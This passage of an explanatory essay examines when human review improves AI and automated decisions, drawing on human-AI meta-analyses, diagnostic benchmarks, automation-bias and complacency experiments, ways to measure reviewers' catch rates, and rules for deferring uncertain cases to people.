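The Knight Capital example shows how improving a machine reduces the value of overseeing it. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, the chance of failure at 0.98 and the chance that a failure causes harm at 0.9. Oversight that lowered the chance of harm to 0.15 would cut the expected loss from $441 million to about $74 million. Testing that instead lowered the chance of failure to 0.1 would cut it to $45 million. Since the factors multiply, adding the same oversight after the testing would save only another $37.5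 million, about a tenth of what it would save without the testing. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic but are not good estimates of Knight's risk, because Srivastava and Sah worked backwards from the actual loss to get the 0.98, and a single loss isn't enough to estimate how likely it was.

### Experiments on people, AI and both together

A human check improves a decision when a machine with a reviewer decides better than the same machine alone. Many experiments instead compare people who have AI with people who don't. This shows whether the AI helps the person, but not whether adding a reviewer improves the machine's decisions.

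*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. The paper expresses each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values around 0.2 conventionally count as small and those around 0.5 as medium.

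Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something like a human check.

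Two of the experiments are especially comparable because they used the same design, interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. In one, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. In the other, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the AI alone was more accurate than people using it.

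A simple version of the break-even condition ignores the time and money spent on checking and counts every mistake equally. Under this version, a person helps when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning that they correct more outputs than they spoil. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. In the hotel-review task, people must have spoiled at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors.

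Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Thomas Malone, a co-author, gave the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The average of −0.23 is only a rough guide because results varied enormously between experiments, which covered whatever tasks researchers had chosen to study. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also used a single performance measure, such as accuracy, which counts a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that people may be worth keeping where they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if they lower average accuracy. The condition depends on how much harm people prevent, which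 a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, with little human involvement. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As before, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

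The second figure is less well supported than the size of the project suggests, because it comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the other figure. Most experiments on working with generative AI still don't measure what the AI would have achieved alone. The automated extraction may also contain errors. The team checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent that repeated samples of the work agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. The agent found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

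### When people and machines complement each other

A person and an AI together can beat either one alone only if each is right on some cases where the other is wrong. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently in the two experiments above, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the hotel reviews. So there was room for improvement in both experiments. The bird watchers achieved most of the possible improvement, but the people judging hotel reviews ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

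For the check to help, someone also has to know which party to believe. A person who is right 55 percent of the time on a two-way choice is barely better than a coin toss. A coin would also be right on half of the AI's errors, but consulting it couldn't improve the AI's answers, because the result of the toss is unrelated to whether the AI is right.

People and AI also don't make their mistakes independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements may rest on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. A reviewer who learned from the same textbooks as the machine may be least likely to catch its mistakes when they come from errors in those textbooks.

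How people and AI work together also matters. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed two datasets in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. In the older one, 1,621 people answered questions about logic or the tone of texts. Some saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply to it. They achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement possible had they always known whether to trust themselves or the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. A reviewer may therefore catch far fewer of a machine's errors than their accuracy without it would suggest, and an organisation that relies on that accuracy to estimate the catch rate will overrate its check.

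In the other set, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, and people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than both. This is a counterexample to the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, because the AI was more accurate than the people, yet the two together still outperformed it. People also did better after talking to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39 percent by itself, and they improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

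Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that back-and-forth conversation works differently from one-way advice. That seems likely, but the two datasets also differ in their questions, participants and AI systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation. In the main analysis, people always worked alone first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result, but a check for both did not change it.

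The study also found that skill at working with AI only partly overlapped with skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it but were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation that appoints its best expert as the reviewer may therefore not be choosing the person who would catch the most errors.

Complementarity may be easier to achieve when people and AI split the work than when both do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, studies with some division of labour had better results, whether the human-AI combination was compared with people alone or with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because studies that divided the work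 may have differed in other ways.

### How far machines have moved in medical diagnosis

If people help mainly where they outperform machines, the value of a human check depends on how good the machines are, and machines have improved quickly since 2023. Diagnosis is a useful example because researchers have given people and successive AI systems the same test.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model generates a result consistent with the case, so that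 missing results don't provide clues. Another model grades the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20 percent right in this first version. GPT-4o got 49.3 percent and o3, an OpenAI model released about a year later, got 78.6 percent. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. It reached 85.5 percent when set for maximum accuracy.

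The full study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, appeared in *Science* in October 2026 alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians using textbooks and online references scored 36 percent. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

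These figures measure each party alone, so they don't show how well a physician would check the system, but they do show that a more accurate system leaves less room for mistaken corrections. Suppose every diagnosis counts equally and a physician corrects half of the machine's errors. With GPT-4o, the physician could wrongly change about half of the correct diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. With a system that is right 83 percent of the time, wrongly changing just over 10 percent of them would cancel the benefit.

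In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued that an AI will probably perform worse if physicians stay involved to correct its mistakes. They limit this claim to cognitive work such as taking a history, diagnosing and prescribing. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence, including a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it had 76 percent.

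Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This fits ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found somewhat more cancers than AI alone. The rest of their evidence comes almost entirely from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. One is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI. The argument still deserves consideration because the 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses point in a similar direction, but these financial interests are a reason to want evidence from actual clinics.

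The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. This may be a good reason to keep physicians involved, but it is more about what patients want than whether physicians or models are more accurate.

### Information from outside the test

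A better reply on accuracy is that people in laboratory tasks lack information they have at work. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that physicians in the 2025 version of Microsoft's test could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues or specialists. Hardly any physician would handle a baffling case that way. In the later study, physicians scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with them, which gives an idea of how much this matters. Neither version compared the AI with the specialist teams who would normally see such patients.

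References explain only part of the gap, since physicians who had them were still 47 points behind. A stronger form of the reply is that the machine never receives some information. Suppose a patient's record omits a medicine they bought abroad, and the AI recommends a drug that interacts badly with it. The recommendation is sensible given the record, so a second expert reading the same record will probably agree with it. A nurse who saw the medicine in the patient's bag can catch the error without being better at diagnosis than the AI or the expert.

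Outside information can help meet the condition by raising the catch rate without adding false overrides. This is how a person who is less accurate than a machine overall can still improve its decisions. Their average accuracy matters much less than whether they know something relevant in the cases the machine gets wrong. A designer can apply this by asking what the reviewer will know that the machine doesn't. If the answer is nothing, and the machine is the better judge of what they both know, the check will probably make decisions worse.

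The advantage may not last, because an organisation can often give the machine the missing information. A hospital could record the consultation, or have the AI ask patients about medicines from abroad. Information that nobody thinks to write down, such as how ill a patient looks compared with yesterday, is harder to supply.

Researchers have begun to test AI in conditions closer to practice. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model received medical profiles and patient histories under emergency room conditions. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. This 12-point gap is smaller than the 33-point gap for emergency cases in Microsoft's simulation, but the models, cases and scoring differed too much for an exact comparison.

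EconoTimes reports that Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To show whether a human check helps, the study would also need physicians who see the AI's assessment before they decide. Michelle Vaccaro recommends that organisations compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on their own work, since in her experience they tend to overestimate how well their existing systems perform. They would learn most by recording how many AI errors people corrected and how many correct outputs they made wrong, because two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly on both.

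## Why human reviewers miss a machine's errors

Experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's incorrect advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases, according to earlier research cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020). Some errors are hard to see, but psychologists have also found several ways working with a machine makes people miss errors they could have caught alone.

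### Attention under a steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an early experiment on complacency, in which 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

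After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

The second result suggests that complacency has causes other than tiredness. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned people watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The people in this experiment had plenty to do, and they probably shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more. That is sensible as long as the machine is right, but it means that an office should worry most about reviewers who check a machine's output between other duties.

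### Following advice and following silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contradictory information.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The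 students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. On the six events with wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one never did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these averages as 41, 3 and 65 percent.

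The students who used the aid estimated that it was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time. They followed its mistakes even though they underrated it, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. Warning people that a tool is fallible may therefore do little, since these students already believed the aid was fallible.

The aid also raised the students' overall score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, because it was right on many ordinary events. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see this improvement but not how badly its staff were checking the aid's output.

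Professional pilots did something similar in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today also describes. The warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Before the flight, they had been reminded that five other indicators would show a real fire. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Reviewers' accounts of how they check are therefore weak evidence that they check carefully.

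### Errors that hardly ever come

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues simulated baggage screening. When they reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold. One explanation is habit, since people who nearly always answer "nothing here" start to give that answer too quickly. Another is a change in the threshold for reporting a target, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, call a criterion shift.

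Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of an urban hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but the session may have differed from the clinic in other ways, such as how hard people concentrated.

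*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. So reviewers might remain good at catching a machine's rare but obvious errors, and miss mainly the subtle ones.

As a machine improves, the errors its reviewers are looking for become rarer. Suppose a machine errs in 20 of every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, so 6 get through. A better machine errs in 2 of every 1,000 cases, and its reviewers, who hardly ever see an error, catch only 40 percent, so about one gets through. The better machine is still much safer, but its reviewers stop fewer than one error per 1,000 cases, down from 14.

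### Advice that seems right

A suggested answer can also change what a careful reviewer notices. Reviewers tend to stay close to the suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring, and to look for features that fit it. A physician who has just read "pneumonia" may examine the cloudy patch on an X-ray and miss a broken rib.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians could tell good advice from bad. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

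Radiologists did 40 percent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38 percent better. Labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference to their performance. Radiologists rated advice with an AI label lower in quality but were no better at resisting it, just as the students' low opinion of their monitoring aid did not protect them.

Radiologists rated the inaccurate advice clearly lower than the accurate advice, while the other physicians marked it down much less. Even so, 28 percent of radiologists got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and about the same share got both right. Among the other physicians, 42 percent got both wrong and 17 percent got both right.

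Two cases are too few to judge whether any one physician is gullible. Nobody in the study diagnosed the cases without advice, and some of these physicians would have made the same mistakes alone, so the figures exaggerate how often the advice misled them. The figures do show that an organisation can't assume its experts will recognise bad advice. The researchers also couldn't predict which physicians would recognise it, because none of the personal characteristics they measured was related to whether they did.

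### Noticing that a machine has got worse

In all of these experiments, people had to catch particular mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, also examined whether physicians notice that a machine is breaking down. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and 0. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues, which gave physicians another sign that something was wrong.

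*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 percent said so.

The physicians' 81 percent accuracy was poor, because accepting every answer while the AI was 90 percent reliable would have made them right about 90 percent of the time. They must have overridden the AI too often, changing more correct answers to wrong ones than they corrected. In the last block, the same physicians overrode it too seldom. The AI was always wrong there, so they could be right only by rejecting its answer, and their 58 percent accuracy is in effect the share of its errors they caught.

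Many physicians evidently rejected the AI's wrong answers one at a time without reporting that the machine had failed. A physician who disagrees with the AI about one recording can attribute this to a difficult recording. To recognise a malfunction, the physician has to keep count of the disagreements and suspect the machine rather than the cases or themselves.

Neely notes that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and that the failure was more abrupt than most failures in practice. The abruptness makes the result more worrying, because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline. The researchers call their evidence initial.

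### Judging before seeing the advice

If advice anchors people, one remedy is to make them decide before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021, in an experiment with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. People relied less on wrong advice with cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem if they can avoid using them.

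In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Judging first did not improve their performance, even in the final block, where they most needed it to. In that block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians split between the groups, chance could explain much of the 13-point gap.

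*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared giving clinicians an AI's opinion on written patient cases before and after they formed their own. Seventy clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, then tabulated where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when the AI gave the second opinion and 85 percent when it gave the first. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

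The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which may explain why this result looks like evidence against judging first. When a machine is that much better than the people using it, anything that makes them rely on it will tend to raise their scores. The trial tested whether clinicians could benefit from good advice and gave them few chances to catch bad advice. The last block of the heart-sound study tested whether people could catch bad advice and gave them few chances to benefit from good advice. People need both abilities in a real workplace.

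The AI in the trial also anchored on the clinician's answer when it received that answer before giving its second opinion. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A clinician might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the clinician's answer. Designers can prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives that answer.

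*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of skin disease, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on 12 images each. Final accuracy was the same whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. However, when they saw the AI's answer first, more people were right only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who also received a written explanation from a language model, the share who followed this pattern rose by 19 percentage points. This measure is rough because the AI made only two or three mistakes per person.

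Together, these studies don't show that judging first reliably raises accuracy. But it also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the machine, a benefit the studies didn't set out to test. An organisation can use that record to see how often the machine's output changes a reviewer's judgement, and whether the change is for the better.

### Explanations

Another popular remedy is to have the machine explain its answer so that the reviewer can spot faulty reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7 percent when the AI also gave explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

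Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and the AI was right on 10 of their 12 images.

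| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the written one had the largest effect. For example, when the AI misread a harmless mole as melanoma, the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was plausible to someone without medical training. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

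The written explanations still gave lay people the largest overall improvement, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the plain version, accuracy was 4.8 points higher when the AI was right and a further 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of reliability, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than the plain version whenever the AI was right in more than about 58 percent of cases. An explanation can therefore improve decisions overall while weakening the human check on the AI's errors. A company that adds explanations because accuracy rose in a trial should not also count them as a safeguard.

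The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from an open-ended list, and wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues see this as resilience due to expertise. It may also be partly because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without the AI. But medical students given the same task relied on the AI more, which suggests that experience helps. Written explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the plain version did, but they brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

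### Displayed confidence

A machine can also display a confidence score, which should help reviewers decide where to look harder. In their chest X-ray study, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians felt less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice. A low confidence score might prompt physicians who have such doubts to check again. Gaube and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to follow sensible advice if it came with an indication of confidence.

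The dermatology study is less encouraging. Lay people who saw only a prediction and a confidence score still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the score clearly did not solve the problem. The loss might have been even greater without the score, but nobody in the study saw a prediction without one.

Like deferral, showing reviewers the machine's confidence score fails when a wrong answer has a high score. The score then gives reviewers one more reason to accept the mistake.

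### Seeded errors, slower work and shorter sessions

Because weapons are rare in baggage, airport software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. The method resembles Parasuraman's changing routine, which kept people alert because it failed often during some periods. An organisation would not make its machine worse to keep reviewers alert, but it can add known errors to their queue and remove them afterwards.

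Seeding has had limited success in improving detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the rare-target effect. Adding common targets to help people find rare ones did not work, nor did having two people search together. The only change that increased detection was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than double screening, though double screening is a demanding standard because a second reader checks every case.

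An organisation could use the bursts as a warm-up, giving reviewers ten minutes on a practice set full of known errors before they start on real cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra false overrides do, as in the break-even condition.

Forcing people to respond more slowly was another of the seven changes that failed. More time per case may still help reviewers who are rushing, but it doesn't prevent the misses that happen because errors are rare. A daily limit on cases is unlikely to be enough for the same reason.

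The evidence on how long review sessions should last is indirect. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in Parasuraman's experiment, so cutting a shift from eight hours to six would probably do little to prevent it. Short sessions devoted entirely to reviewing seem more promising, because people whose only task was monitoring detected failures well. However, that experiment used half-hour sessions and a simple simulation, so it can't show how long a reviewer of loan applications or medical reports stays attentive.

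### How an organisation can measure its catch rate

Seeded errors are more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues used mammograms with known results in this way, and Neely recommends that any executive who relies on human oversight do the same with a machine's errors. Staff insert cases that they know the machine got wrong, count how many the reviewers correct, and withdraw each case before anyone acts on it.

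The seeded errors should be rare. Suppose a machine errs once in 500 cases, and ten reviewers each check 100 cases a day. Adding one seeded error per 500 cases gives two a day, so collecting 50 takes 25 working days. Adding one per 50 cases would give 50 within three days, but reviewers would then meet errors 11 times as often as usual and would probably catch a larger share of them. The test would then overstate how well reviewers normally perform, as would the study by Evans and colleagues if it had tested radiologists only in the special session.

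Seeding more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70 percent, give or take about 13 percentage points. If they catch 140 of 200, the estimate is still 70 percent, but the margin shrinks to about 6 points. Fifty errors are enough to distinguish a working check from a useless one, but not to rank individual reviewers.

The errors should also resemble those the machine makes, since a reviewer may catch every absurd output and miss every plausible one. The best source is the machine's own past mistakes, including ones discovered only through complaints or later events. Staff should add some outputs they know are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They can also use these outputs to measure the rate of false overrides.

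Where seeding errors is impractical, two people can independently review the same sample of real cases. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 found by both. The first reviewer caught 18 of the 24 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 75 percent and a total of about 40 errors. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If both miss the same subtle errors, the true catch rate is lower, so the organisation should treat 75 percent as an upper estimate.

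Reviewers' override rate is much easier to collect, but it can't replace either method. A reviewer who changes 1 percent of outputs may be catching nearly all of an excellent machine's errors or hardly any of a poor one's.

None of these tests shows whether the machine is getting worse, and most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not report such a decline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone such as a developer monitors results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. If reliability falls from 90 to 60 percent, errors in 20 cases rise from about 2 to about 8, which a single reviewer might attribute to chance. In 1,000 cases with known outcomes, they rise from about 100 to about 400. To detect the decline, the organisation has to check the later outcomes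 of a random sample of cases, including those that nobody questioned.

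## Sending uncertain cases to a person

A reviewer who checks everything spends most of the day on cases the machine got right. With deferral, the machine instead decides the cases it will probably get right and passes the rest to a person. The organisation has to choose which cases to pass on, and engineers worked out the basic rule for this long before modern AI.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that is allowed to refuse to answer. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost *c*, which is some fraction of an error. If the machine's most probable answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The machine should therefore refuse when:

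**1 − p > c**

If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its answer is at least 80 percent likely to be right. This rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example that once the probability is known to be above 80 percent, it makes no difference whether it is above 88 or above 96. When there are only two possible answers, the better one is at least 50 percent likely to be right, so if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error, refusing is never worthwhile.

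Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it refuses. Suppose that lowering the acceptable chance of error from 10 to 9 percent makes a machine refuse 50 more cases in every 1,000. Each of those cases had a 9 to 10 percent chance of error, so the machine makes about 4.75 fewer errors. Adding up these steps gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers, provided that the machine's probabilities are right.

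This version of the rule counts all errors equally, which would be a mistake in cancer screening. Only about 6 in 1,000 women in the German programme had cancer, so a tool that called every examination normal would be right 99.4 percent of the time and miss every cancer. The designer has to give each kind of error its own weight. If missing a cancer is 1,000 times as bad as having a radiologist read the images, the tool should clear a woman by itself only when her chance of cancer is below 1 in 1,000.

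### When the person also makes mistakes

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same cost, as if whoever takes over always did equally well. In practice the person may also get the case wrong, and may find some cases much harder than others. The rule then becomes:

**defer case x if the machine's chance of error on x > the person's chance of error on x + the cost of referral**

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a system minimises mistakes by referring the cases that a person is less likely than the model to get wrong. They noted that a penalty for each referral is easy to add.

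In an invented example, people get 8 percent of cases wrong, and referring a case is 2 percent as bad as an error. The machine should defer when its chance of error is above 10 percent, that is, when its confidence is below 90 percent. An office handles 1,000 cases a day, and 120 of them meet this condition, but the staff have time to read only 80.

If the office changes nothing, the queue grows by 40 cases a day and reaches 200 after five working days. The office could instead refer only the 80 least certain cases and let the machine decide the other 40. If the machine's confidence in the 120 cases is spread evenly between 50 and 90 percent, this lowers the cut-off to about 77 percent, and the machine gets about 6.7 of the 40 cases wrong, compared with 3.2 for people. Staff could also hurry through all 120 cases, which causes fewer errors than lowering the cut-off as long as their error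 rate stays below about 10.9 percent.

The office could also hire more readers. With the lower cut-off, the machine has a 23 percent chance of error on the least certain case it keeps. Having a person read that case would prevent about 0.15 errors on average and cost the equivalent of 0.02 errors, so another reader would be well worth paying for. The shortage of readers would be much worse in a crisis, when the number of uncertain cases can jump in a day.

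### Learning which cases to pass on

To apply the extended rule, a machine needs an estimate of how well the person will do on each case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning this estimate from past decisions, a method they called learning to defer. They showed that Chow's kind of refusal is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

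The training data consist of past cases, each with its correct answer and the person's decision. For each case, the model makes a prediction and chooses whether to use it or pass the case to the person. The training penalty depends on the model's error if it uses its prediction and on the person's error if it passes the case. Training reduces the total penalty, so the model learns to pass the cases that the person handles better, which are not always the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

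Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag simplified the training by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer and, if the person was right, also rewards deferring. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method produces the ideal rule for when to defer.

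Training the two parts together also lets a limited model specialise in what the person can't do. In one test, a simulated person recognised five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for a system that trained one model on the images and another on the person's reliability, then compared their confidence.

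The main practical obstacle is collecting human decisions on a large number of cases. Mozannar and Sontag reduced this burden by training a model on a smaller sample to predict when people would be wrong, then using its predictions to fill in the rest. Staff also differ from one another and change jobs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes newer methods that choose among several experts, and one that learns to defer to a population of experts.

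### Coverage and accuracy

A machine's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Lower coverage usually makes the machine more accurate on the cases it keeps, but gives people more work. Mozannar and Sontag measured this trade-off on small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. They simulated a typical person using the labels that 50 online workers had given each picture. This simulated person labelled 95.2 percent of all the pictures correctly.

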